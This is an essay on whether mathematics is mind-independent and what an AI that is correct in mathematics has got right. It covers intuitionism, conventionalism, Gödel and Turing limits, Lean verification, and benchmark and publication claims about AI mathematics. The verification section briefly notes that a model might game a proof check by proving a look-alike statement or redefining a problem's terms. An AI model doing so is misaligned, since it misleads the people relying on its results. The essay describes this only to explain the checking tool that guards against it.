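The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer set out the foundations of intuitionism in his 1907 dissertation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2008), he thought that mathematics needs no language and begins with the experience of time. In his account, one moment gives way to the next but stays in memory, so the mind holds two distinct things, the present moment and the remembered one. Ignoring everything else about them leaves the idea of two, and repeating this step gives 3, 4 and so on.

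Brouwer's student Arend Heyting explained what this means for theorems. Heyting (1956), in *Disputation*, wrote a dialogue in which an intuitionist takes "2 + 2 = 3 + 1" as short for a report. The report is that he has carried out two mental constructions, one for each side, and found that they lead to the same result. To bring out the difference from ordinary mathematics, the intuitionist compares two definitions:

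- *k* is the largest prime such that *k* − 1 is also prime, or 1 if there is no largest.
- *l* is the largest prime such that *l* − 2 is also prime, or 1 if there is no largest.

The number *k* is 3, because 2 and 3 are the only primes next to each other. Nobody can calculate *l*, because nobody knows whether the twin primes conjecture is true. Most mathematicians would still say that *l* is a definite number. Intuitionists hold that a mathematical object exists only if someone can construct it, so for them the definition of *l* does not yet define a number.

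His opponent supposes that someone proves the conjecture on 1 January 1970, so that *l* = 1, and asks whether *l* was equal to 1 the day before. The intuitionist answers that nobody had proved the conjecture by then. If his opponent is asking for more than that, the intuitionist thinks the question is about a world of mathematical things that exist independently of our knowledge, and he does not want mathematics to depend on whether such a world exists.

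Heyting also gave the logical words new meanings, in terms of proof:

- A proof of "*A* or *B*" is a proof of *A* or a proof of *B*.
- A proof of "if *A*, then *B*" is a method for turning any proof of *A* into a proof of *B*.
- A proof of "not *A*" is a method for turning any proof of *A* into a contradiction.

By these rules, a mathematician may assert "*A* or not *A*" only after *A* has been proved or refuted. No one has proved or refuted Goldbach's conjecture, so intuitionists consider it neither true nor false yet.

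This does not mean that the conjecture has some third status between true and false. Suppose someone tried to refute "*A* or not *A*". They would have to rule out *A*, but ruling out *A* is the same as proving "not *A*", and that would make "*A* or not *A*" true. The attempt contradicts itself, so intuitionists accept

$$\neg\neg(A \vee \neg A)$$

even though they do not accept $A \vee \neg A$ in general. Nobody will ever be able to point to a statement and prove that it is an exception.

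### How much of mathematics changes

Intuitionists keep most of elementary arithmetic. They agree that 2 + 3 = 5 and that every whole number above 1 has a prime factorisation. They also accept that any particular number is either prime or not, because a calculation would settle the question.

Intuitionists accept that there are infinitely many primes too, because the familiar proof can be turned into a method for finding them. Heyting (1974), in *Intuitionistic Views on the Nature of Mathematics*, adds 1 to the product of the numbers from 1 to *n*. Every prime factor of the result is greater than *n*. If *n* is 5, the result is 121, which is 11 × 11, so the method finds the prime 11.

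The real numbers change more under intuitionism. We can define a real number *r* by testing Goldbach's conjecture on 4, 6, 8 and so on, and writing down a fraction after each test. The first fraction is ½, and each further success halves it. If a number ever fails, the fraction stays the same from then on. The fractions converge to *r*, which is 0 if the conjecture is true and greater than 0 if it is false. We can calculate *r* to as many decimal places as we like, but an intuitionist can't assert that *r* either equals 0 or does not.

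Brouwer went further and accepted principles that contradict ordinary mathematics, including one by which every function defined on all the real numbers is continuous. His fixed point theorem, one of his best-known results, does not hold by his later standards, although an approximate version does.

Intuitionism makes mathematics depend on minds, but not on what anyone wants to be true. Someone who carries out the constructions for 2 + 2 and 3 + 1 can't choose to make them come out differently. It is less clear whose mind matters. Heyting says that his mathematical thoughts belong in the first instance to his own mind. Brouwer wrote about a Creating Subject, an idealised mind that makes no mistakes and never runs out of time or space. Since there is only one such mind, the problem of different people's constructions failing to match doesn't arise.

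However, the more intuitionists idealize this mind, the less their view differs from realism, because what a perfect mind could construct does not seem to depend on what any actual person has thought. If they count only the constructions that somebody has performed, their view remains distinct from realism, but mathematical truth then changes whenever someone proves something new. Most mathematicians have been unwilling to accept that, or to give up the results that intuitionists reject.

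### Truth from the rules of language

Conventionalists can accept all of ordinary mathematics. Rudolf Carnap and other philosophers of the 1930s held that logical truths are by-products of how people use words such as "and", "not" and "if". In *Logical Conventionalism*, the philosopher Jared Warren defends an updated version. He claims that a language's linguistic conventions fully explain which of its sentences are logical truths. Warren thinks the rules for using "or" and "not" alone make "Snow is white or it is not" true, whereas the truth of "Snow is white" depends on both what the words mean and what color snow is.

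An obvious objection is that if conventions make a logical truth true, it seems that it could have been false, since people could have had different conventions. *Warren's Conventionalism*, a handout by the philosopher Ted Sider, gives Warren's reply that different conventions would only have given the same words another meaning. If English speakers had used "bachelor" for any young man, the sentence "Bachelors are unmarried" would have been false, but there still could not have been a married bachelor in our sense of the word. When people describe a possible situation, even one before there were any humans, they use their own language and follow its rules. Warren can therefore accept step 2, that mathematics holds in every possible world, while rejecting step 1.

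Arthur Prior's invented word "tonk" puts pressure on the claim that rules are enough to make sentences true. It has two rules:

1. From *A*, one may infer "*A* tonk *B*".
2. From "*A* tonk *B*", one may infer *B*.

The rules for "tonk" let one infer "2 + 3 = 5 tonk 2 + 3 = 6" from "2 + 3 = 5", and then infer "2 + 3 = 6" from that. Anyone who adopts "tonk" can prove every sentence in the same way. Most philosophers conclude that some sets of rules fail to give a word a meaning. According to Sider, Warren instead accepts that every sentence of the enlarged language is true, but says they no longer mean what they used to. "2 + 3 = 6" would be a true sentence in a useless language, and 2 + 3 would still be 5. This position is consistent, but it makes it very easy for a sentence to be true.

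### Quine's regress

W. V. Quine's objection is older and more famous. There are infinitely many logical truths, so people can't have made each one true by a separate decision. They would have to adopt general conventions, such as this one:

> (M) Whenever *x* is true and "if *x*, then *y*" is true, *y* is true.

Suppose "It is raining" and "If it is raining, the streets are wet" are both true. To apply M, one has to reason that if these two sentences fit the description in M, then "The streets are wet" is true; that they do fit it; and that "The streets are wet" is therefore true. This is itself an inference of the kind M permits, so applying M requires a further use of M, which requires another, and so on. People need logic to apply the conventions, so logic can't have come from them.

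Warren replies that Quine treats conventions as announcements. Children follow the grammar of their language years before anyone states a rule to them, and Warren thinks people follow rules of inference in the same way. Somebody who follows M moves from the two sentences to the third without consulting M or deducing anything from it.

Quine had considered this reply, and suspected that calling a habit an unstated convention adds nothing to saying that people firmly accept certain sentences. In *Revisiting Quine on Truth by Convention*, Warren answers that following unstated rules of inference involves more than firmly accepting sentences. An example supports him. Everyone firmly accepts that there are dogs, but a man who denied it would just be badly mistaken about animals. If he accepted "*A* and *B*" while refusing to accept *A*, we would doubt that he meant by "and" what we mean.

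This seems to stop the regress, because following a rule is different from inferring something from a statement of it. Golan raises a more technical difficulty in *An Argument from Proof Theory against Implicit Conventionalism*. Warren says that people who follow the basic rules thereby also follow any rule they could derive by combining them. But some rules can't be derived this way, even though adding them would not make any new theorem provable. Golan argues that conventionalists have not made clear what their view implies about these rules.

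Warren extends conventionalism to mathematics in *Shadows of Syntax* (2020). He treats the standard axioms of arithmetic as rules of inference, which are automatically valid because they help to fix what words like "number" mean. Arithmetic is a harder case than logic because questions about what a set of rules can prove are also questions about whole numbers, which is why most pluralists made an exception for arithmetic. If conventions settle all questions about whole numbers, they also settle what the conventions themselves allow, yet it seems there should be a plain fact about that. A conventionalist has to explain how such facts can come before arithmetic when they look just like facts of arithmetic.

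Ludwig Wittgenstein held a related view, though Hacker, in *A Normative Conception of Necessity*, denies that he was a full-blooded conventionalist. On Hacker's reading, Wittgenstein thought that an equation is a rule for replacing one description with another, and does not itself describe anything. The equation 3 × 4 = 12 lets us go from "three rows of four chairs" to "twelve chairs". If someone then counts eleven, people assume that he miscounted or that somebody took a chair, not that the equation is false.

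### If everyone believed that 2 + 3 = 6

In *Math is Subjunctively Objective* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tests whether a truth depends on minds. He imagines that a burst of particles hits his brain, so that he pictures two dots and three dots and sees six. He would then say that 2 + 3 = 6, but he would be wrong. Even if the burst hit everybody, two sheep and three sheep would still make five sheep, and a farmer who expected six would be wrong.

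The word "subjunctively" refers to statements about what would be the case. Yudkowsky thinks that he can consistently say all of the following:

1. 2 + 3 = 5.
2. If I came to believe that 2 + 3 = 6, it would still be 5.
3. If I came to believe that 2 + 3 = 6, I would say that it was 6 whatever anyone thought.

An imaginary critic objects to the second statement. When Yudkowsky imagines having a different belief, he still does the sum with his present brain, so of course he gets 5. The critic thinks this creates the illusion of a fact outside the brain. Yudkowsky agrees that he can only imagine things with his present brain, but he denies that this makes the question about his brain. A calculator works out what 2 + 3 is. If it were instead working out what it will display when someone presses the keys, any answer it displayed would be correct.

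The test shows that "2 + 3 = 5" does not mean "people think that 2 + 3 = 5". This rules out the crudest kind of mind-dependence, which neither Warren nor Heyting held. Warren would say that if everyone started using "6" for the number five, they would be speaking a different language, and that if they merely made a mistake, they would be breaking their own rules. Heyting would say that the constructions for 2 + 3 and 6 do not match, whatever people believe. So a conventionalist and an intuitionist can both give the answer Yudkowsky wants.

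The test is also easy to pass. Someone with a strong conviction on any subject will probably think it would remain true even if everyone changed their minds. An early commenter on the essay similarly asked whether being unable to imagine otherwise shows anything more than a limited imagination.

The sheep example has a separate difficulty, because the fact that two sheep and three sheep make five is about sheep as well as numbers. Three drops of water added to two may make one large drop, and nobody thinks this refutes arithmetic. Another reader pointed out that using addition in the world requires the further claim that combining the objects works like adding the numbers, which observation has to support.

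Yudkowsky argues that something lies behind all the examples. Sheep, rocks and electronic calculators give the same results, and each can be used to predict the others, so he thinks they must have "something like a common cause". But numbers don't cause anything, as the Benacerraf–Field challenge assumes, so whatever lies behind the examples can't literally be a cause. When the critic asks where this fact about 2 + 3 is, Yudkowsky says he doesn't know.

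Yudkowsky does give some reason to trust his belief, by comparing his brain to a psychiatrist who gives evidence in court. The psychiatrist would have called the defendant insane if the defence had been paying, but the judge is paying, so his opinion depends on the defendant and is good evidence. The comparison helps only up to a point, because an honest psychiatrist would have given a different opinion if the defendant had been different. On the orthodox view, 2 + 3 could not have been different, so nobody can check a brain by asking what it would have concluded if the sum had been 6. Yudkowsky gives a good reason to distrust a damaged brain, but he leaves the reliability of a healthy one mostly unexplained.

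### The tortoise who would not take the step

People often want more from mathematics than independence of belief. They also expect a good proof to convince anyone who understands it. Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and a mathematician, made fun of this expectation in a dialogue of 1895. Achilles shows a tortoise an argument from geometry:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
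- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles tells it that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise accepts this too and has Achilles write it down as premise C, but still does not accept Z. Achilles then says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. That becomes premise D, and the list never ends.

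Achilles goes wrong by treating a step of reasoning as one more thing to believe. However many premises the tortoise accepts, it still has to infer the conclusion from them, and accepting another premise can't replace that step. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) connect the dialogue with Quine's regress, which has the same form.

### Whether some mind rejects every argument

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that for any argument there is some possible mind that would not accept it. He begins with the number of possible minds. If we consider only those that a trillion bits of information could describe, a claim about all of them has about

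$$2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

chances to be false. This is suggestive, but a claim can be true of any number of cases. There are infinitely many even numbers above 2, and none of them is prime.

His other, better reason is that a mind is a physical system, so accepting an argument is a physical event in it. If that event is a transistor putting out +3 volts, an engineer could build an almost identical system with one extra part that switches the output to −3 volts at that moment. The extra part would work however good the argument was. Yudkowsky concludes that whether an argument persuades a mind depends on how the mind works.

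Yudkowsky was mainly criticising the hope that any AI would discover the true morality for itself. His readers later argued over whether his reasoning also covers mathematics and science. It clearly does, because nothing in it is specific to morality. The engineer could add the part to a machine that checks proofs, and there could be a mind like the tortoise, which never infers "*B*" from "*A*" and "if *A*, then *B*".

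Minds can also differ over evidence without breaking any rule of probability. Suppose someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. A rule due to Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the probability that the next ball is red:

$$\frac{\text{red balls so far} + 1}{\text{all balls so far} + 2} = \frac{4+1}{5+2} = \frac{5}{7}$$

Yudkowsky points out that another mind with different starting assumptions about the barrel could update them correctly and arrive at 2/7. Yet another might be certain from the start that each ball had a one in four chance of being red, independently of the others. After a hundred red balls in a row, it would still give the next ball a one in four chance of being red, because it assumes that no ball carries information about any other.

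Some readers replied that people who say a proof would convince anyone mean anyone rational, so they weren't talking about such minds. But it is hard to say what "rational" means. If a rational mind is defined as one that accepts our proofs, then every rational mind trivially accepts them, and we could say the same of any set of opinions.

It is better to define a rational mind as one that tends to reach true conclusions from many kinds of evidence. Under this definition, it is a discovery that rational minds use the step the tortoise is missing, since minds that don't use it so often reach false conclusions. The definition makes sense only if there are already truths for the mind to reach, so although it explains why rational minds would agree about mathematics, their agreement can't be what makes mathematics objective.

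Another suggestion is to count only minds that could survive. A creature that does not want to die, knows that a drink is poisonous, and still concludes that it should drink it will soon die. But survival requires good reasoning only about some matters. People can live comfortably while ignoring scientific evidence, sometimes because their friends or employers reward them for it.

Objectivity requires only that at most one party to a disagreement can be right, and the party who is wrong may never be persuaded. The Earth would be just as old even if there were a mind that no evidence could convince of its age. Universal agreement would not be enough for objectivity either. If one engineer built every mind in existence with the same fault, they could all agree because of that fault.

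Some capable mathematicians, the intuitionists, have read the proofs that use "*A* or not *A*" and do not accept them. If they mean something different by "or" and "not", as Warren would say, then they and other mathematicians are not disagreeing. If they mean the same, at most one side is right, and a century of argument has not persuaded the other. Neither possibility counts against objectivity, though Yudkowsky's argument doesn't help us decide between them.

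### Whether aliens would count as we do

Some possible mind would reject arithmetic, but such minds may be unlikely to exist. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that aliens would probably share our arithmetic. Any intelligence that evolves has limited time, memory and materials, so it will tend to find simple ideas before complicated ones. He also thought that simple ideas are sparse, so a simple procedure that gives nearly the same results as counting is probably just counting.

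Minsky supported this with an experiment on Turing machines, which are minimal computers that read and write symbols on a tape by following a short list of rules. He and his student Daniel Bobrow looked at the first few thousand of the simplest machines. Most stopped or got stuck in a loop. The few that did something more interesting all did much the same thing. They kept adding one symbol at a time to a string, which Minsky regarded as a kind of counting. A rival to counting would presumably need many more rules, so he expected an evolving mind to find ordinary counting long before it found the rival.

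This makes it plausible that aliens would have whole numbers. However, a machine that lengthens a string does not understand addition, and a different way of listing simple machines might have put other behaviour first. The argument gives little reason to think aliens would accept the axiom of choice, which is far from one of the simplest ideas a mind could find.

Heyting made a similar distinction between simple and complicated mathematics, though for people rather than aliens. In 1974 he thought there was strong evidence that everyone constructs small numbers in the same way, but he was less confident that people fully understand one another about complicated structures.

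### Why agreement among AI systems is weak evidence

Agreement among AI systems is weak evidence that every mind must accept the same mathematics, even though these systems might seem to be the nearest thing to aliens that anyone can study. Language models from competing companies all give 5 as the sum of 2 and 3, and they use the same concepts of group, prime and set. But they learned from human writing, much of it the same. Similarly, someone who has read a news agency's report in one newspaper learns nothing more about the event by reading the same report in two others.

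Let *C* be the claim that almost any capable mind would arrive at human mathematics on its own, and let *E* be the agreement between the models. The agreement supports *C* only if it was more likely given *C* than given its negation. But models that learn from human textbooks will agree with the textbooks in either case:

$$\frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)} \approx 1$$

This concerns whether minds converge, not whether the mathematics is correct. When a model produces a new proof and a separate program verifies every step, that is good evidence that the theorem follows from the axioms, regardless of where the model learned its concepts.

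Systems that develop mathematics for themselves would be more informative. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Gabriel Poesia and colleagues describe a system that learned without human proofs. It started from axioms for logic, arithmetic or groups, made up its own conjectures, and improved by trying to prove them. However, the researchers chose the axioms and the formal language, so the system could not have arrived at a different arithmetic.

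In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, George Tsoukalas and colleagues (2025) let a system define new concepts and make conjectures, starting from a few basic ideas. Most definitions lead nowhere, so the researchers had a language model write and improve programs that scored which concepts were worth pursuing. This helped the system find concepts in elementary number theory, but the model had learned from human texts, so human ideas about what is interesting may have guided the search. A better test of Minsky's prediction would be to put a system that had seen no human mathematics in an environment where keeping track of quantities was useful, and see whether it came up with numbers.

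## What an AI that is correct in mathematics has got right

Step 3 of the inference is that this AI gets mathematics right. A sound program asserts no falsehoods, and a complete one asserts every truth. A program can easily have either property alone. A program that prints nothing is sound, and one that prints every sentence of arithmetic, including both "7 is prime" and "7 is not prime", is complete. But no program can be both sound and complete about arithmetic.

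### Why no program can list exactly the truths of arithmetic

Gödel's incompleteness theorem already implies this, but a result about computers that goes back to Alan Turing gives an easier proof. Some programs halt and others run forever. A program could test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halt if it reaches an even number that is not the sum of two primes. It will run forever if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so anyone who could always tell which programs halt could settle the conjecture.

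No program can always tell:

1. Suppose that a program *D* can. Given any program and any input, *D* correctly answers whether that program halts on that input.
2. Write a new program *T*, which takes the text of a program as its input. *T* uses *D* to find out whether that program would halt if someone ran it on its own text. If *D* answers yes, *T* loops forever. If *D* answers no, *T* halts.
3. Run *T* on its own text. If *D* answers that *T* will halt, *T* loops forever. If *D* answers that *T* will not halt, *T* halts.
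4. *D* is wrong either way, so there is no such program.

A program that listed the truths of arithmetic would do what *D* cannot:

1. A finished computation is a finite series of steps, and Gödel's method of numbering proofs also works for computations. So "program *p* halts on input *n*" amounts to an arithmetical statement, that some whole number encodes a finished run of *p* on *n*.
2. Suppose that a program *L* lists every truth of arithmetic and no falsehoods.
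3. For any *p* and *n*, either the statement that *p* halts on *n* or its negation is true, so one of them eventually appears in the list.
4. To find out whether *p* halts on *n*, run *L* and wait to see which one appears. That would do the job of *D*, which is impossible, so *L* is impossible too.

Intuitionists would reject line 3, but platonists and most pluralists accept it for arithmetic.

The proof holds however much memory, running time or ingenuity a program has, so it also applies to a better-trained model. A model that keeps receiving new axioms from people isn't a fixed program, but its correctness then depends on those people choosing true axioms. Allowing a program to revise its answers helps a little. It could answer "runs forever" about every program and switch to "halts" if that program stops. Each answer would eventually be right, but some would be false in the meantime,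 and nobody could tell in general which answers were final.

"Correct in mathematics" can therefore mean sound (everything the system asserts is true), but never complete (it asserts every mathematical truth). A system that asserts nothing is also sound, so it matters how much a sound system asserts.

### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

It is hard to establish that an AI model is sound by examining it, but easier to check each proof it produces. Mathematicians increasingly do this with Lean, a programming language for writing statements and proofs so explicitly that a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel examines only the finished proof, regardless of how it was found, and accepts or rejects it. As SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out when OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs in August, this removes the need to trust the model.

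If the kernel works properly and accepts a proof of a formal statement *S*, then *S* follows from the axioms:

$$\text{axioms} \vdash S$$

Before anyone can conclude that a theorem stated in English is true, the axioms must also be true and *S* must mean the same as the English statement, and the kernel checks neither of these conditions.

Lean users can declare any axiom they like. Someone who declared that 0 = 1 could prove every statement, and the kernel would accept the proofs. The two provers with rival axioms for set theory could also both obtain certificates. A careful examiner therefore also checks which axioms a proof uses. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom used a stricter checker called Comparator, which allows only Lean's three standard axioms. One of these is a form of the axiom of choice, which Lean's mathematical library uses to derive "*A* or not *A*" for every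 statement. An intuitionist could therefore agree that the kernel had made no mistake and still reject the theorem.

Comparator also guards against cheating. A model might prove a statement that only resembles the problem, or redefine a word in the problem so that the answer becomes trivial. Comparator accepts a proof only if the statement and all the definitions behind it match a trusted copy, and it runs the whole proof through the kernel again. People still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment they run in. Epoch AI, the research organisation that built the test, concedes in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that Lean surely has bugs but predicts that false proofs will very rarely get through.

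Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, has a different reservation. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but basically as an appeal to authority. He would not claim to know a result was true until he had studied the proof and convinced himself. This is a fair point about what Friedman knows, though most mathematicians already rely on theorems whose proofs they have never read.

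### Faithful and unfaithful formalisation

Friedman's article shows a Lean statement of the ancient theorem that no fraction multiplied by itself gives 2. It is about rational numbers, which Lean writes as ℚ. Changing one symbol, from ℚ to ℤ, makes it about whole numbers instead:

```
¬ ∃ q : ℚ, q * q = 2
¬ ∃ q : ℤ, q * q = 2
```

Both statements are true, and the kernel would accept a correct proof of either. But the version with ℤ is almost trivial, since 1 × 1 is too small and 2 × 2 is too big. Anyone who presented it as the theorem about fractions would have a valid proof of the wrong statement.

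The same kind of slip can make a famous open problem trivial. According to the Erdős–Straus conjecture, for every whole number *n* above 2 there are whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z*, with 1 ≤ *x* < *y* < *z*, such that

$$\frac{4}{n} = \frac{1}{x} + \frac{1}{y} + \frac{1}{z}$$

For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. When Lean divides one natural number by another, it drops the remainder, so 4/5 becomes 0. If someone forgets to specify that the equation 4/*n* = 1/*x* + 1/*y* + 1/*z* is about fractions, then *x* = 2, *y* = 3 and *z* = 4 work for every *n* above 4, because both sides are 0. For the two remaining cases, 3 and 4, *x* = 1, *y* = 2 and *z* = 3 work. An AI system could prove this version in seconds.

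Sometimes the English wording of a problem is ambiguous. George Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI system on 353 formal statements of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom report that those nine statements covered seven problems, only four of which the system unambiguously resolved. One of the other three used the word "density", which has several meanings. The system disproved the claim on one reading and proved it on another, and a third reading is still open. These counts are the closest thing to a measured error rate, but they aren't quite one, because the collection deliberately included parts and variants of problems.

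A formal proof can also differ from the written proof that accompanies it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution, with a Lean proof, to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the Lean proof supports the theorem but does not show that the written proof is correct.

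### FrontierMath and its answer key

The best-known score for AI in mathematics comes from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems by expert mathematicians. Tier 4 is its hardest part. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula, and gets a point if the answer is correct, without giving a formal proof. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 98% on Tier 4 for the model of that name, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, on an Italian company's blog, gives 97.6%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 problems in the current version. Epoch normally leaves out the two public ones, so 97.6% would mean 40 out of 41.

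This result is remarkable, but it does not measure soundness. Under Epoch's rules, a wrong answer and no answer both score zero, so guessing cannot lower a model's score. Once a model has used about two-thirds of its text allowance, it must submit an answer, even if that answer is a guess.

The answer key can also be wrong. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June, Epoch released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Experts had written and vetted the problems, but a perfect mathematician would still have lost marks on the old version wherever the expected answer was wrong.

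OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and has access to part of it, including 28 of the 48 problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. There is some evidence that the access made little difference, since OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. But these are small samples, and a result for one model may not hold for later ones.

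### Open problems under a fixed budget

An AI cannot copy the answer to a problem that is still open. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that he considered among the hardest and most interesting still open in August 2026. Five AI models each got one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and had to produce a proof or disproof that Comparator accepted.

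A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68. The other four models resolved none. Later attempts with larger budgets and different settings brought Astra's total to five and cost over $220,000 in computing. Astra repeatedly failed on most of the others.

One of those five was a question from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. The powers of two are an example, since all sixteen selections from {1, 2, 4, 8} have different totals. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also works, and its largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, however small the fraction, there is a set whose largest member is less than that fraction of 2ⁿ.

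The benchmark may understate what Astra can do, because a model can find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean. An earlier OpenAI proof about distances between points was 18 pages long, but its Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on an advanced result that nobody had yet formalised. The First Proof project avoids this difficulty by using human referees. In its second round, thirty experts judged 39 submissions from four AI systems on ten problems with unpublished solutions, and seven of the problems received at least one passing grade. Referees can recognise a good argument with a repairable gap, but their judgements are less certain than a check by Lean's kernel.

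In its 66 failures in the fixed-budget run, Astra ran out of budget without an accepted proof. These count as missing answers rather than false claims, because Comparator would have rejected any faulty proof. So step 3 is most secure when "this AI" means the model together with the checker. But step 4 concerns the model's own reasoning, and the checker's reliability is little evidence about that.

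A correct answer to a problem listed as open may not be a discovery. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how Bloom pointed out that the model had only found published solutions he had missed.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the families and special cases for another 27%. It also noted that 42%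 came with a complete Lean proof, but that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors, and some did. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* lists problems with their proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs like these are normal in advanced mathematics.

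Independent checking has been slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found seven that seemed relevant to him, only one of which had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to have errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes asking another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the high-profile results and getting the reply that it was "a serious hallucination". At least one of the two models was wrong, so fluent mathematical output needs checking.

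OpenAI's release did help with Bloom's list. As of 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in that release. This figure isn't comparable with Astra's 2 out of 68, because it includes solutions by any person or AI system, at any cost.

Later claims have been larger and harder to assess. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework behind particle physics, but it withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examined it. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the distribution of prime numbers. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) relays a newspaper report that researchers have verified this proof,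 but a second-hand account is weak evidence for such a large claim.

Correct proofs may also add little to people's understanding. The same article quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim on OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry. The result made his work easier, but nobody had finished checking the proof, and he did not know whether anyone understood it.

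### What one checked theorem amounts to

Philosophers can agree that a Lean proof is valid and still disagree about what the machine has got right. They could disagree in this way about Astra's disproof of Erdős's conjecture even if the disproof has no flaw and its formal statement accurately expresses the conjecture.

On the platonist view, Astra has found a fact about numbers that was already true before anyone asked about it. The proof establishes this fact only if the axioms are true of those numbers, and Lean does not check whether they are.

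Fictionalists hold that the theorem is strictly false, because it is true only if certain sets of numbers exist, and they deny that any do. On their view, Astra was right only that the theorem follows from the axioms.

Most pluralists would agree with the platonist here, because the theorem is about finite sets of whole numbers. They would not agree if Astra had settled the continuum hypothesis by adding an axiom.

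Conventionalists hold that the theorem is true because of the rules people follow when they use words like "number". On this view, Astra has worked out a consequence of those rules that nobody had noticed in more than ninety years.

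## Why knowing all of mathematics does not tell you which world is actual

Suppose an AI could do what no program can do, and knew every truth of mathematics. It still wouldn't know whether it was raining in Paris. The inference hides this because "true everywhere" sounds so much like "everything that is true". Step 2 is about every world:

$$\text{For every mathematical truth } m \text{ and every world } w,\; m \text{ is true in } w.$$

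Step 5 needs a claim about every truth:

$$\text{For every } p \text{ that is true in the actual world},\; p \text{ follows from mathematics.}$$

Concluding that an AI is right about every subject because its mathematics is right in every possible world is a scope error, a mistake about what the word "every" applies to. Knowing all of mathematics doesn't tell you which world is actual, just as memorizing a book found in every room of a hotel doesn't tell a guest which room they are in.

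If mathematical truths are true in every possible world, so is everything that follows from them. You could therefore work out from mathematics which world is actual only if nothing were contingent. You can't deduce from mathematics whether it is raining in Paris, for example, because that is contingent.

### Eight worlds and a theorem

In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) identified a statement's content with the possibilities it rules out, and worked out a way to measure it. In their main example, a census of three people records whether each is male or female and young or old, which allows 64 results. The statement that one person, *a*, is male and young and another, *b*, is female and young fits four of these results and rules out the other 60.

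A census that recorded only age would have eight possible results, because three yes-or-no facts can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 ways. Call the three people Ada, Ben and Cleo, and treat the results as eight equally likely worlds. The amount of information in a statement, measured in bits, is then

$$\log_2 \frac{\text{number of worlds before learning it}}{\text{number of worlds after learning it}}$$

| What someone learns | Worlds left | Information |
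|---|---|---|
| Ada is young | 4 | 1 bit |
| Ada and Ben are not both young | 6 | about 0.42 bits |
| Ada and Ben are young and Cleo is old | 1 | 3 bits |
| 17 × 19 = 323 | 8 | 0 bits |

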